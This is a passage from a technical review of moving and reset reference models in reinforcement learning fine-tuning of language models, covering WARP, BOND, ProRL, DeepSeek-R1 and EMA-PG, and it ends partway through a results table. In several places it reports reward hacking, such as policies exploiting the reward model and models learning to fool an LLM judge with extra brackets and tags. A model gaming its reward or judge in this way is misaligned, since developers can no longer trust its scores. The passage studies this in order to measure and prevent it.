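The ordinary average keeps the shared component and shrinks the rest, which should lower drift with little loss of reward. Spherical interpolation rescales the average to full length, so the shared component grows by 38 percent. The measurements fit this pattern. Ordinary averaging mainly lowered the KL to the starting model, while spherical interpolation raised the reward above that of either policy and slightly raised the KL.

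In the example, the ordinary and spherical averages lie on the same line from the starting point, so a longer step along that line would turn the ordinary average into the spherical one. When Ramé and colleagues tried longer steps, the ordinary average did about as well as the spherical one at low KL but still did worse at high KL, perhaps because the angle differs between layers.

### The return towards the start

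In the last stage, a larger $\eta$ keeps more of both the reward and the drift. As $\eta$ increased in the experiments, KL rose almost in proportion, while reward rose quickly at first and then levelled off. Returning part of the way to the start therefore removes a larger share of the drift than of the reward.

That alone doesn't make the return better than early stopping, since an ordinary training run also gains most of its reward early. In the two-weight example used for Elastic Reset, a partial return always did worse than stopping sooner. In WARP, however, points on the line between the merged model and the start had higher rewards than the original training runs at the same KL.

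Much of this advantage came from merging separate runs. Applying the return to a single policy gave a much smaller gain. First averaging four checkpoints from the same run, taken between steps 6,000 and 9,000, did not help. Checkpoints from one run presumably share most of their peculiarities, so averaging them cancels little. Merging more runs, up to five, gave better results.

With $\eta=0.3$, the next iteration begins 30 percent of the way from the current iteration's start to the merged model. Drift still builds up because the return is towards that start, not the original model. If each merged model were 10 units from its iteration's start, always in the same direction, the second to fifth iterations would begin 3, 6, 9 and 12 units from the original model, and the fifth merged model would be 22 units away. If each return were towards the original model instead, with the same $\eta$,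 the iterations would begin less than 4.3 units from it and the merged models would stay within 14.3.

Ramé and colleagues tested both targets in one iteration and found similar curves of reward against KL. They chose the iteration's own start because a constant $\eta$ then lets the policy keep progressing to higher KL. Like the version of Elastic Reset that never returns its average to the start, WARP slows drift but does not cap it. Ramé and colleagues also tried beginning the second iteration at $\eta=0.5$, which gave better results at high KL, while $\eta=0.3$ was better below a KL of 65.

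### Reward at equal drift

Ramé and colleagues used Gemma 7B, an open Google model, as the policy and trained it on conversational prompts. They compared the averaged reference with a frozen one at several values of $\beta$, before any merging.

With a frozen reference and $\beta=0.1$, the reward quickly levelled off at about $-0.62$. With $\beta=0.01$, the frozen reference matched the averaged one at low KL but then levelled off at about $-0.46$. With no penalty, the reward rose very fast, largely because the policy exploited the reward model, and the KL reached 200 after about 1,000 steps. The run with the averaged reference had the best overall trade-off between reward and KL, at $\beta=0.1$. (One sentence in the paper gives $w=0.1$ for this run, but the appendix gives 0.01 for all runs with an averaged reference.)

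This comparison isolates the effect of the reference better than any other in the paper, but it did not include a run with a frozen reference and a $\beta$ that falls during training, which would be the natural test of the annealing explanation. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, lowering $\beta$ from round to round closed only part of the gap to hard updates, so annealing may not explain everything.

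The reward curves also can't show overoptimization, because Ramé and colleagues trained against the largest reward model available to them and had no larger one for an independent check. They acknowledge that the reward model's scores are reliable only near the starting model. Higher reward at high KL could therefore mean either better answers or a policy that has learned to exploit the reward model.

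### Judged preferences and benchmarks

To check the results without relying on the reward model, the researchers compared each policy's answers to new prompts with those of Mistral's models. An answer judged "slightly better", "better" or "much better" scored 0.5, 1 or 1.5, with negative scores for worse answers and zero for ties.

| Model | Against Mixtral 8x7B | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mistral 7B v1 |
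|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B 1.0 | −0.08 | −0.01 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 7B 1.1 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Averaged reference only | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| WARP, iteration 1 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| WARP, iteration 2 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| WARP, iteration 3 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| WARP, iteration 4 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| WARP, iteration 5 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.45 |

One full iteration scored 0.05 to 0.07 points higher than the averaged reference alone, and two more iterations added another 0.03 to 0.05. After that, the scores stopped improving. The table doesn't include a policy trained with a frozen reference under the same conditions, so the averaged reference's own contribution to these preferences is unknown.

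Gemma 1.1 cannot fill that gap. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model was trained with J-BOND, an algorithm that also uses an averaged reference. The near-tie in the table is therefore between two methods that both move the reference.

The same problem affects the benchmark results, which compare the third iteration of WARP with Gemma 1.1:

| Benchmark | Gemma 7B 1.1 | WARP |
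|---|---|---|
| MBPP (programming) | 39.0 | 45.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 46.9 | 50.0 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 56.4 | 57.6 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 55.6 | 66.8 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 25.6 | 31.0 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 53.1 | 58.8 |

WARP scored higher on all six benchmarks, with the largest gain on GSM8K. The smallest programming gain, on HumanEval, is five of 164 problems. These results show that WARP produced a capable model, but measuring retention also requires the starting model's scores, which the paper does not report. WARP may have preserved the starting model's mathematical ability, improved it, or reduced it less than J-BOND did.

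### What the moving reference does in BOND

*Best-of-N sampling* draws $N$ answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward. It works well but multiplies the cost of every answer by $N$. BOND (best-of-N distillation) trains a policy to produce such an answer in a single attempt. If exact repeats are rare, the distribution it aims for is

$$\pi_N(y)\approx N\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,p(y)^{N-1}$$

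where $p(y)$ is the probability that a random answer from the reference scores no higher than $y$. This is also the exact solution of the usual KL-penalized objective with $\log p(y)$ as the reward and $\beta=1/(N-1)$.

Training towards a large $N$ takes a lot of compute, so Sessa and colleagues keep $N$ small and update the reference repeatedly. The best of two answers from a best-of-2 model is equivalent to the best of four from the original, and ten rounds are equivalent to the best of 1,024. The equivalent $\beta$ falls from 1 after the first round to $1/1{,}023$ after the tenth. With a fixed reward, ten hard updates would have lowered it only to $1/10$. It falls further here because each update also replaces the answers that the policy's answers are ranked against.

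In best-of-$N$ sampling, drift grows much more slowly than $N$. The policy is about $\ln N-(N-1)/N$ nats from its reference, so each further doubling of $N$ adds roughly 0.7 nats, and the best-of-1,024 policy is 5.9 nats from the starting model.

J-BOND is the practical version, and its reference has several jobs. For each prompt, the algorithm:

1. Draws one answer from the policy and two from the reference.
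2. Trains the policy to imitate the better of the reference's two answers.
3. Gives the policy's own answer a reward of $-\log 16$ if it scores below both reference answers, and zero otherwise.
4. Penalizes the policy's departure from the reference.

The algorithm applies a soft update to the reference after each training step, with $w=0.02$ in the main experiments. The reference supplies training examples and competitors, and the algorithm also measures KL from it.

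An early experiment on news summaries separated the effect of moving the reference from that of averaging it. With a frozen reference, the reward levelled off, sooner for smaller $N$. With a hard update every 1,000 steps, the reward kept rising, but the policy moved further along essentially the same curve of reward against KL, so the trade-off did not improve.

The averaged reference did improve the trade-off between reward and KL. On Gemma 7B, Sessa and colleagues compared soft updates at $w=0.02$ with a hard update every 50 steps. The reward rose equally fast in both runs, but the KL to the starting model was significantly lower with soft updates. They treat the two settings as roughly equivalent, although the soft reference lags behind the policy by 49 steps and the hard one by only about 25 on average. An older reference should also have slowed the reward, but it did not, so the result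 still favours soft updates.

On the smaller Gemma 2B, faster averaging raised the reward faster across $w$ values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. An extra KL penalty towards the moving reference slowed drift and improved the trade-off between reward and KL. J-BOND also beat REINFORCE with a frozen reference at four values of $\beta$ from 0.001 to 1, but the two methods differ in the whole training algorithm, not only in how they handle the reference. All of these comparisons measure reward and KL, so they don't show the effect on retention.

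### Cost and later use

The five iterations of WARP used 9,000, 7,000, 7,000, 5,000 and 5,000 steps for each of two policies. The total of 66,000 steps is more than seven times that of one 9,000-step run. Stopping after the third iteration, which had the best judged scores, would take 46,000 steps. The two policies can train in parallel, and the final model takes no more computation to run than any other of its size. Ramé and colleagues call the extra training "a feature rather than a bug" because it gives developers a way to turn more computation into better alignment. But their single runs end at 9,000 steps, so they do not show how much one longer run would gain from the same computation.

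The averaged reference adds less overhead than the rest of WARP, since it needs only one more set of weights than training without a reference. In 2026, Zhang and Ba also replaced the fixed reference with a moving average in reinforcement learning for reasoning and agent tasks, and combined it with a new estimator of the KL divergence.

### KL as a stand-in for retention

Ramé and colleagues measure forgotten knowledge by the KL to the starting model throughout the reward experiments. Their appendix gives one reason to trust KL as a general warning sign, which is that two answers from the same policy to the same prompt became more alike as KL rose.

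Reward models often favour long answers, and the appendix also shows that WARP's answers grew longer with training. At the same KL, the policy from the third iteration wrote longer answers than the one from the first. Two policies can therefore be equally far from the starting model in KL even if one has more of a known fault. Subtracting 0.0005 from the reward for each unit of length fixed the length problem. Merging a policy trained with this penalty and one trained without it gave shorter answers and a better trade-off between reward and KL.

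Policies at equal KL could differ in knowledge and skills in the same way, especially since the prompts were all conversational. The return stage would make this easy to test, because changing $\eta$ produces models at any distance from the start with no further training. A developer could run the six benchmarks on these models, the starting model, and a policy trained with a frozen reference. If the frozen-reference policy scored lower at the same KL, that would be direct evidence that WARP preserves abilities as well as limiting drift.

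## ProRL: resetting the reference in long reinforcement learning runs

WARP and BOND train against a model of human preferences. Since 2025, much reinforcement learning has instead used problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a known result or code with test cases. The reward in these cases measures correctness rather than human preference, so a higher score is not evidence of better alignment.

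Findings about the reference model carry over between preference training and training on mathematics. A hard update to the reference lets the policy drift further whatever the reward is, and both kinds of training can damage unrelated abilities. Overoptimization is much less of a risk in mathematics, because a correct answer stays correct however far the policy has drifted.

Long runs on such problems tend to stall. Many use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each problem and gives answer $i$, with reward $r_i$, the advantage

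$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. If all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, the policy learns nothing from them. *Scaling Up RL*, an NVIDIA technical report (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), attributes much of the stalling to *entropy collapse*, in which the policy concentrates its probability on a few outputs early in training and its samples become too alike to learn from.

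### The dispute over the KL penalty

One response is to drop the reference. DAPO, an open recipe from 2025, has no KL penalty, and Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5 and Olmo as also omitting it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual argument that the penalty is needlessly conservative for long chains of reasoning. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) sets the penalty's coefficient $\beta$ to zero because earlier work found that the penalty can do harm when the reward is exact.

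Ackermann and colleagues tested the penalty with both exact and inexact rewards. They trained two Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, using either a program or a small language model to judge correctness. The reference stayed frozen throughout. The table gives the percentage of test problems each model solved.

| Judge | Parameters | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 |
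| Program | 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 |
| Language model | 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 |
| Language model | 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 |

When a program judged the answers, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy and made little difference to the larger model's. When a language model judged them, the larger model collapsed without the penalty. Models trained without the penalty learned to fool the judge by adding extra brackets and tags, even though the judge was given the correct answer. The argument for dropping the penalty therefore requires an exact reward, which human preferences never provide.

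A small penalty may also be worth keeping when rewards are exact. A reward of 0 or 1 does not distinguish a policy that uses one correct method from a policy that uses ten. The exact solution of the penalized objective multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so if the reference uses one correct method three times as often as another, the solution does too. This remains true after any number of rounds solved exactly. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that without a penalty, its idealized policy collapses onto the valid strategies that were most likely at the start.

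Because real rounds are not exact, resets risk reducing variety. If the policy has almost stopped using a correct method by the time of a reset, the new reference will rarely use it either, and the penalty will no longer help to bring it back.

### The recipe

ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), which NVIDIA introduced in 2025, keeps a small penalty and resets the reference. The starting model is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which already writes coherent chains of reasoning. *Scaling Up RL* argues that the case for removing the penalty often concerns base models with no supervised fine-tuning, so it may not apply here. Training proceeds as follows:

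1. Sample 16 answers to each of 256 problems and score them with programs. A sampling temperature of 1.2 makes the answers more varied.
2. Discard problems on which all the answers are right or all are wrong.
3. Make four GRPO updates, with $\beta=0.0001$. As in DAPO, the clipping limits leave more room for raising a token's probability than for lowering it.
4. Monitor validation scores, response length, entropy, and the KL to the reference.
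5. If the validation scores drop sharply or stop improving, copy a recent policy into the reference and clear the optimizer's memory. NVIDIA calls this a *hard reset*.

The optimizer, AdamW, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient and uses them to set the direction and size of the next step. Clearing its memory restarts these averages.

### How a tiny penalty could stall training

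ProRL's stated reason for the resets is that the KL term increasingly dominates the loss and shrinks the policy's updates. That is surprising for such a small $\beta$. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that, with rewards of 0 and 1, each exact round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta=0.0001$, the factor is $e^{10{,}000}$, so one exact round would solve almost every problem on which the starting model ever succeeds. The exact solution therefore gives no reason to reset.

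The logged loss is also a misleading measure of the imbalance. GRPO's advantages average zero within each group, so the reward part of the loss starts near zero at each new batch, even when its gradient is large. Almost any KL term can therefore make up most of the logged loss without accounting for most of the update.

But the penalty can still have a strong effect on individual tokens. For a sampled token, let $\rho$ be its probability under the reference divided by its probability under the policy. *Scaling Up RL* estimates the KL as $\rho-\log\rho-1$, whose gradient is

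$$\nabla_\theta(\rho-\log\rho-1)=(1-\rho)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$$

If the reference gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the policy now gives it 0.00005, then $\rho=10{,}000$ and $\beta(\rho-1)$ is about 1, as large as a typical advantage. Such tokens are rare, but a batch of 4,096 long answers contains millions of tokens. After a reset, $\rho$ is 1 everywhere, so the pull toward the reference disappears.

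This would also explain how such a small penalty can slow entropy collapse, since it pushes hardest on tokens that the policy has almost stopped using. When the samples come from the current policy, this gradient is on average that of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)$, the divergence in the opposite direction. If the reference divides its answers equally between two methods and the policy keeps only one, the usual KL is 0.69 nats, but the opposite one is infinite. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) notes that researchers had done little to test how such choices affect performance.

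### Eight runs

NVIDIA trained the model in eight consecutive runs, usually changing something between them:

| Run | Hard reset | Other changes | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | Four kinds of task; about 8,000 tokens of context | Scores rose, then became unstable and fell |
| 2 | At the start | None | Scores rose again; length stayed fairly stable |
| 3 | None described | Instruction-following data added | Answers suddenly grew longer because the policy repeated itself and failed to stop |
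| 4–5 | None described | Penalty for answers that do not end properly | Answers became somewhat shorter; gains levelled off |
| 6–7 | Two | 32 answers per problem instead of 16 | Length and scores rose |
| 8 | None described | About 16,000 tokens of context; back to 16 answers | Small gains on hard mathematics, larger gains elsewhere |

NVIDIA later gave the length of the original training as 2,000 steps. *Scaling Up RL* mentions "hundreds of thousands of steps", but 16,000 GPU-hours on 32 GPUs is 500 hours, which would allow at most 18 seconds per step. Hard resets were far less frequent here (three in 2,000 steps) than in trust-region DPO (14 in 478).

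The KL divergence from the reference model sometimes spiked when scores stopped improving, but *Scaling Up RL* does not report the total drift from the starting model.

Entropy fell sharply early in training under plain GRPO with no penalty. Setting $\beta$ to 0.0001, using DAPO's asymmetric clipping, or adding an adaptive entropy bonus each slowed the fall. This comparison isolates the effect of the penalty but not of the reset. With a poor reward, even a larger penalty may only delay collapse. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with the model's own certainty as the reward, and it still collapsed at $\beta=0.005$, only later.

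### Reference or optimizer?

Run 2 is the best evidence for the hard reset because it used the same data and settings as Run 1. When the researchers continued Run 1 without a reset, its score on Codeforces, a set of programming contest problems, dropped sharply. After the reset, validation scores improved. But NVIDIA reset the reference and the optimizer together, and no ablation separates their effects.

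Clearing the optimizer state could plausibly cause the recovery by itself. With AdamW's usual settings and no gradient clipping, a single gradient 100 times the normal size shrinks the next updates to less than a third of their usual length. The effect is still noticeable 2,000 updates later, which is 500 training steps at four updates each. Clearing the state removes it immediately. The first update after clearing is also unusually large, about four times the normal length if the gradients are mostly noise, and could move the policy off a plateau.

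*Scaling Up RL* describes copying "a more recent snapshot" of the policy into the reference but does not specify whether Run 2 continued from the damaged weights or from a copy saved before the decline. If it continued from the earlier copy, returning to those weights would account for some of the recovery.

A fair test would start four runs from the same checkpoint, resetting only the reference in one, only the optimizer in another, both in the third, and neither in the fourth. A fifth run with $\beta=0$ would show whether resetting the reference has any effect that removing the KL penalty does not.

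*ARMOR* (2026) comes close to isolating the effect of changing the reference. It took the best policy from a run that had begun to overoptimize, made it the reference, and resumed training at several values of $\beta$. Weak penalties did not prevent the decline, and strong ones kept the policy too close to the reference to improve. This is evidence that a new reference is not enough by itself, though ARMOR's training differs from NVIDIA's.

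*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found a clearer benefit in controlled experiments that trained models from scratch with a sparse reward. Without a penalty, GRPO's error rose during training. A penalty for moving away from the policy that generated the current batch stabilized training. Because this reference changes with every batch, the penalty does not limit total drift.

### ProRL v2

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed with ProRL v2, which trains for more than 3,000 steps. It resets the reference every 200 to 500 steps, which would mean 6 to 15 resets in 3,000 steps, or earlier if the KL spikes or validation scores stall. Unlike in the original ProRL, the resets preserve the optimizer state, according to NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2*.

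The model trained for 3,000 steps outperformed the 2,000-step model overall, even though its training context was half as long. Long training can therefore keep working without clearing the optimizer. Clearing it may still have caused the recovery in Run 2, because ProRL v2 differed in many other ways, including how it calculates advantages and its intermittent penalty on long answers.

The new version also changed the KL estimate to $\tfrac12(\log\rho)^2$, with $\log\rho$ limited to between $-10$ and 10. For the earlier example token with $\rho=10{,}000$, this makes the penalty's gradient about a thousand times smaller. If rare tokens caused the original stalls, this change should reduce the need for resets, but NVIDIA did not report a run without resets.

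ProRL also describes the new reference inconsistently, calling it the current best checkpoint in one passage and the current policy in another. These could be very different models when a fall in validation scores triggers the reset.

### What the model gained

Over the starting model, *Scaling Up RL* reports average gains of 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in coding, 54.8 on logic puzzles, 25.1 in science and 18.1 in instruction following. The body of the report gives 15.7 for mathematics, 25.9 for science and 22.0 for instruction following, and does not explain the differences.

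Part of the gain on logic puzzles comes from better formatting. The starting model put its answers in a mathematical box instead of the required tags, so it failed even easy arithmetic and algebra tasks. The trained model did well on those tasks but often made no meaningful progress on harder puzzles.

The researchers also used parts of the test benchmarks for validation, including AIME 2024, Codeforces and GPQA Diamond. They used these scores to decide when to reset and what to change, which gives ProRL an advantage over any method without such adjustments. That advantage is unlikely to explain all of a gain this large, but there is no frozen-reference run of the same length to show how much came from resetting.

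All the benchmarks fall within the five trained domains, so they don't measure whether the model retains its other abilities. ProRL v2's claim of strong out-of-distribution performance is also based on mathematics, code and puzzles. A developer would need to test translation, factual recall, open conversation and refusals of harmful requests to find out what the model loses over 2,000 or 3,000 steps of this training.

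### Practice at Moonshot and DeepSeek

ProRL did not introduce resets to reasoning models. Huang and colleagues identify them in Moonshot AI's Kimi K1.5 and K2, which train with a squared loss:

$$\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big)\Big)^2$$

The reference is the latest policy at the start of each round, and $\bar r(x)$ is its average reward on the problem. If the reference solves a problem a quarter of the time and $\beta=1$, the loss pushes the policy to raise the log probability of a correct answer by 0.75 and lower that of a wrong one by 0.25. These targets would make the probabilities sum to 1.11, so the policy cannot meet them all. Huang and colleagues show that this mismatch biases training towards the reference, and that a larger $\beta$ reduces the resulting error. Lambert lists Kimi K3 among the recipes with no KL penalty,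 so Moonshot seems to have moved away from this approach.

Huang and colleagues also present ProRL as an example of the resets their theory supports. But the theory's guarantees do not cover ProRL, because its penalty is very weak and it makes only four updates per batch.

DeepSeek reset the reference at the most regular intervals. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training R1-Zero, which learned to reason by reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning. The run lasted 10,400 steps with $\beta=0.001$, and the latest policy replaced the reference every 400 steps, or 25 times before the final step. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

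The main R1 model had the same reset schedule in its first reinforcement learning stage, after a small amount of fine-tuning on examples of reasoning. DeepSeek tested the model before and after this stage on a much wider range of abilities than NVIDIA did:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 59.0 | 74.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 74.1 | 83.8 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 89.8 | 91.1 |
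| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 17.8 | 28.2 |
| C-SimpleQA (factual questions in Chinese) | 58.8 | 64.2 |
| IF-Eval (instruction following) | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (judged answers) | 50.1 | 55.8 |
| Arena-Hard (judged answers) | 77.0 | 73.2 |

Of these tests, only Arena-Hard shows a loss. A very large model can evidently retain its abilities well with regular resets, but the table has no frozen-reference run for comparison. The gain in factual recall may have come from reinforcement learning restoring access to knowledge that the fine-tuning had suppressed, since R1-Zero, which came from the same base model without the fine-tuning, scored 30.3 on SimpleQA.

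DeepSeek was much more cautious with learned rewards. R1's second reinforcement learning stage lasted 1,700 steps and used preference-based rewards only in the last 400, because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. If the reset schedule stayed the same, the reference changed once during those 400 steps.

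## EMA-PG: a slowly moving reference at the level of tokens

ProRL and DeepSeek-R1 keep the reference fixed for hundreds of steps and then replace it all at once. EMA Policy Gradient (EMA-PG), which Zhang and Ba posted in February 2026 and later revised, moves the reference a little at a time. It takes a reinforcement learning method such as GRPO, makes the reference a moving average of the policy, and computes the KL penalty from more of the model's next-token probabilities. These two changes are independent, so their effects need to be separated.

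### The target network

The idea of a moving reference comes from deep Q-learning, a method that trains a network to predict how much reward each action will eventually bring. The training target for one prediction includes the network's prediction for the next situation. If the same weights produce the prediction and the target, every update also shifts the target, and training can become unstable. Deep Q-learning therefore computes the targets with a second network, the *target network*, whose weights lag behind the first network's.

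In EMA-PG, the reference model plays the part of the target network. The analogy is loose, because a target network supplies the values that the main network learns, while the reference only supplies the penalty. The reward still comes from outside. Training works as follows:

1. Sample a group of answers to each prompt, score them, and compute each answer's advantage as in GRPO.
2. Update the policy's weights $\theta$ with the policy gradient, minus $\beta$ times the gradient of the KL to the current reference.
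3. After every tenth step, update the reference's weights: $\phi\leftarrow\eta\,\phi+(1-\eta)\,\theta$.

Here $\eta$ is the old reference's share of the mixture, which was written $1-w$ earlier. It is unrelated to the $\eta$ in WARP's return towards the start.

### How fast the policy moves

Zhang and Ba analyse the gap between the policy and its reference, $\delta=\theta-\phi$. For small gaps, the KL divergence is approximately quadratic:

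$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_\phi)\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}F\,\delta$$

$F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the policy's answers are to changes in its weights. Its eigenvectors are directions in weight space, and the eigenvalue $\lambda$ of a direction is large if a small move along it changes the answers a lot. The gradient of the penalty is $F\delta$, so we can treat each of these directions separately.

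Let $g$ be the reward gradient along one direction and $\alpha$ the learning rate. If the reference moves at every step, the two updates are

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\alpha g-\alpha\beta\lambda\,\delta_t,\qquad \phi_{t+1}=\eta\,\phi_t+(1-\eta)\,\theta_t$$

Subtracting the second from the first, and writing $c=\alpha\beta\lambda$, gives

$$\delta_{t+1}=(\eta-c)\,\delta_t+\alpha g$$

Each step multiplies the old gap by $\eta-c$ and adds a fixed amount. The gap settles only if this multiplier lies between $-1$ and 1. It is always below 1, so the only danger is a multiplier of $-1$ or less. Stability therefore requires

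$$\alpha\beta\lambda_{\max}<1+\eta$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. Below $\eta$, the gap approaches its final value smoothly. Between $\eta$ and $1+\eta$, it overshoots and swings back by less each time, and beyond that the swings grow.

With a frozen reference, $\eta=1$ and the limit is 2. Moving the reference never relaxes the stability condition, and at $\eta=0.99$ it lowers the limit only to 1.99. The value of $\lambda_{\max}$ is difficult to compute for a large model, but it is at most the average squared length of the gradient of an answer's log probability, which a developer can estimate from samples.

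Once the gap stops changing, it equals $\alpha g/(1-\eta+c)$. Substituting this into the policy's update gives the speed at which the policy keeps moving:

$$\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t=\alpha g\cdot\frac{1-\eta}{1-\eta+c}$$

Without a penalty, the policy would move by $\alpha g$ per step, so the fraction is the share of that speed it keeps. With $\eta=0.99$ and $c=0.01$, the share is one half. With a frozen reference, $1-\eta$ is zero and the policy eventually stops. The next table shows movement along one direction with these values, in units of $\alpha g$.

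| Steps | Distance with no penalty | Distance with a moving reference | Gap to the moving reference | Distance with a frozen reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 72 | 43 | 63 |
| 300 | 300 | 175 | 50 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 525 | 50 | 100 |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | 1,525 | 50 | 100 |

As in trust-region DPO and WARP, the moving reference slows drift but does not bound it. Between steps 1,000 and 3,000, the KL to the starting model grows more than eightfold in the quadratic approximation, while the KL to the current reference stays constant.

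The reference mostly slows the changes that affect the answers most. At $\eta=0.99$, the policy keeps 99 percent of its speed in a direction with $c=0.0001$ but only 1 percent in one with $c=1$. This could help retention if the changes it slows most were the ones that damage other abilities, but the Fisher matrix here describes only answers to the training prompts. A direction that barely affects those answers can still matter for Welsh translation, and the reference would hardly slow the policy in that direction.

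These formulas assume a constant gradient, a constant Fisher matrix, and plain gradient steps. The actual training used Adam, which rescales the gradient for each weight, so a developer can't calculate a safe $\beta$ by putting the published learning rate into the stability condition. The derivation is more useful for its qualitative result, that a constant reward gradient eventually moves the weights at a constant rate.

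### What the recommended rate means

Zhang and Ba recommend $\eta=0.99$, applied every 10 steps. The reference trails the policy by about 990 steps under these settings, according to the earlier lag formula. The first version of the paper recommended 0.9 to 0.95, which gives a lag of 90 to 190 steps at the same interval.

Updating the reference every tenth step also changes the speed formula, because the reference closes only about 0.1 percent of the gap per training step. In a direction with $c=0.01$, the policy settles at about 9 percent of its free speed, compared with 50 percent if the reference were updated at every step. Using the same $\eta$ but updating at every step would therefore make the constraint much looser.

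At this rate, the steady state takes a long time to reach. The published search curves cover about 300 steps, enough for 30 reference updates. By then, at 0.99, the starting model still makes up 74 percent of the reference. If the policy had moved in a straight line at constant speed, the reference would have covered only 14 percent of the policy's path, compared with 50 percent at 0.95 and 71 percent at 0.9.

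Over a short run, the recommended reference is therefore close to a frozen one. Any advantage at 0.99 would have to come from a slightly weaker pull toward the reference late in training, or from a longer run. Whether the method bounds drift or only slows it matters little over 300 steps but becomes very important by 3,000.

Rounding may have frozen the reference in some of the trust-region DPO runs, and it is an even greater risk at such slow rates. With a learning rate of 0.000001, Adam can move a weight by roughly 0.0003 in 300 updates, so a soft update at $\eta=0.99$ would add at most 0.000003 to the reference weight. That is far too little to change a weight near 0.02 stored in bfloat16.

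### Penalizing tokens or whole answers

Gorbatovski et al. and Ramé et al. had already used averaged references for preference training. Zhang and Ba argue that their own method differs in the level at which it measures the KL. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Let $\ell_n$ be the log of the ratio of the $n$-th token's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference, both given the preceding text. The log ratio for the whole answer is the sum of the $\ell_n$.

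A *sequence-level* penalty uses the KL between distributions over whole answers, as in the standard objective. A *token-level* penalty adds up the KL between next-token distributions at each position in the sampled text, but ignores how the policy's earlier choices affect which text it reaches. The two gradients are

$$\text{sequence: }\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_n\Big(\sum_{m\ge n}\ell_m\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_n)\Big],\qquad \text{token: }\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_n\ell_n\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_n)\Big]$$

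where $\pi_\theta(y_n)$ is short for the probability of the $n$-th token given the prompt and the text so far. The sequence-level penalty on a token includes the divergence of every token after it. The token-level penalty on the same token depends only on its own divergence.

Suppose a model can begin a solution with method A or method B, and the reference assigns both openings the same probability. Finishing method A correctly requires a token to which the reference assigns a probability of one in a thousand, while method B uses only common tokens. A sequence-level penalty discourages the opening that leads to A, because the rare token will later add about 6.9 nats to the penalty. A token-level penalty treats the two openings the same and applies only when the policy reaches the rare token.

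The sequence-level version is the true gradient of the standard objective, so the exact solution given earlier applies to it and not to the token-level version. However, it is noisier. If the log ratios of the tokens in a 1,000-token answer are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.1, their sum has a standard deviation of about 3.2. The first token's weight in the gradient is then about 32 times as noisy as under the token-level penalty, and most of that noise comes from tokens that the first one barely influenced.

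Zhang and Ba conclude that long reasoning with reliable rewards calls for token-level KL. That is plausible for accuracy, but token-level KL is worse at limiting drift because it ignores where a choice leads. The policy can move towards kinds of text that the reference rarely produces and be penalized only for the first unusual tokens.

### Top-k KL and an extra term

At each position, the exact token-level KL is a sum over the whole vocabulary, often 100,000 to 200,000 tokens. Storing these probabilities takes a lot of memory, so developers usually estimate the KL from the one token that the policy sampled. *Top-k KL* computes the sum exactly for the $k$ most probable tokens and estimates the rest from a sample. Zhang and Ba proved that, when the sampling distributions match, this estimate is never noisier than the purely sampled one. They used $k=32$ in their main comparison of rates.

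The appendix also shows that a straightforward implementation does not produce the correct gradient. When the policy's own top tokens define the set, the gradient contains an extra piece:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathrm{KL}+\nabla_\theta\sum_{j\in\text{top }k}\pi_\theta(j)$$

Minimizing the second term lowers the total probability of the $k$ likeliest tokens and raises that of all the others. This acts much like an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for staying varied. The term contains no reference probabilities, so it would push the policy the same way even if the policy and the reference were identical. The first published version of the algorithm lacked the correction that removes this term, although the paper described the algorithm's gradient as unbiased.

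### Results on search questions

For the search experiments, Zhang and Ba trained Qwen2.5-3B, a base model with 3 billion parameters, to answer questions with a search engine. The model reasons, sends queries, reads the results and then answers. The reinforcement learning loss covers only the tokens the model generates, not the retrieved text. The training questions came from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and the tests used these two datasets and five that the model had not trained on. The method in the table's last column differs from GRPO only in its moving reference.

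| Test | Before training | WARP | GRPO, frozen reference | GRPO, EMA reference |
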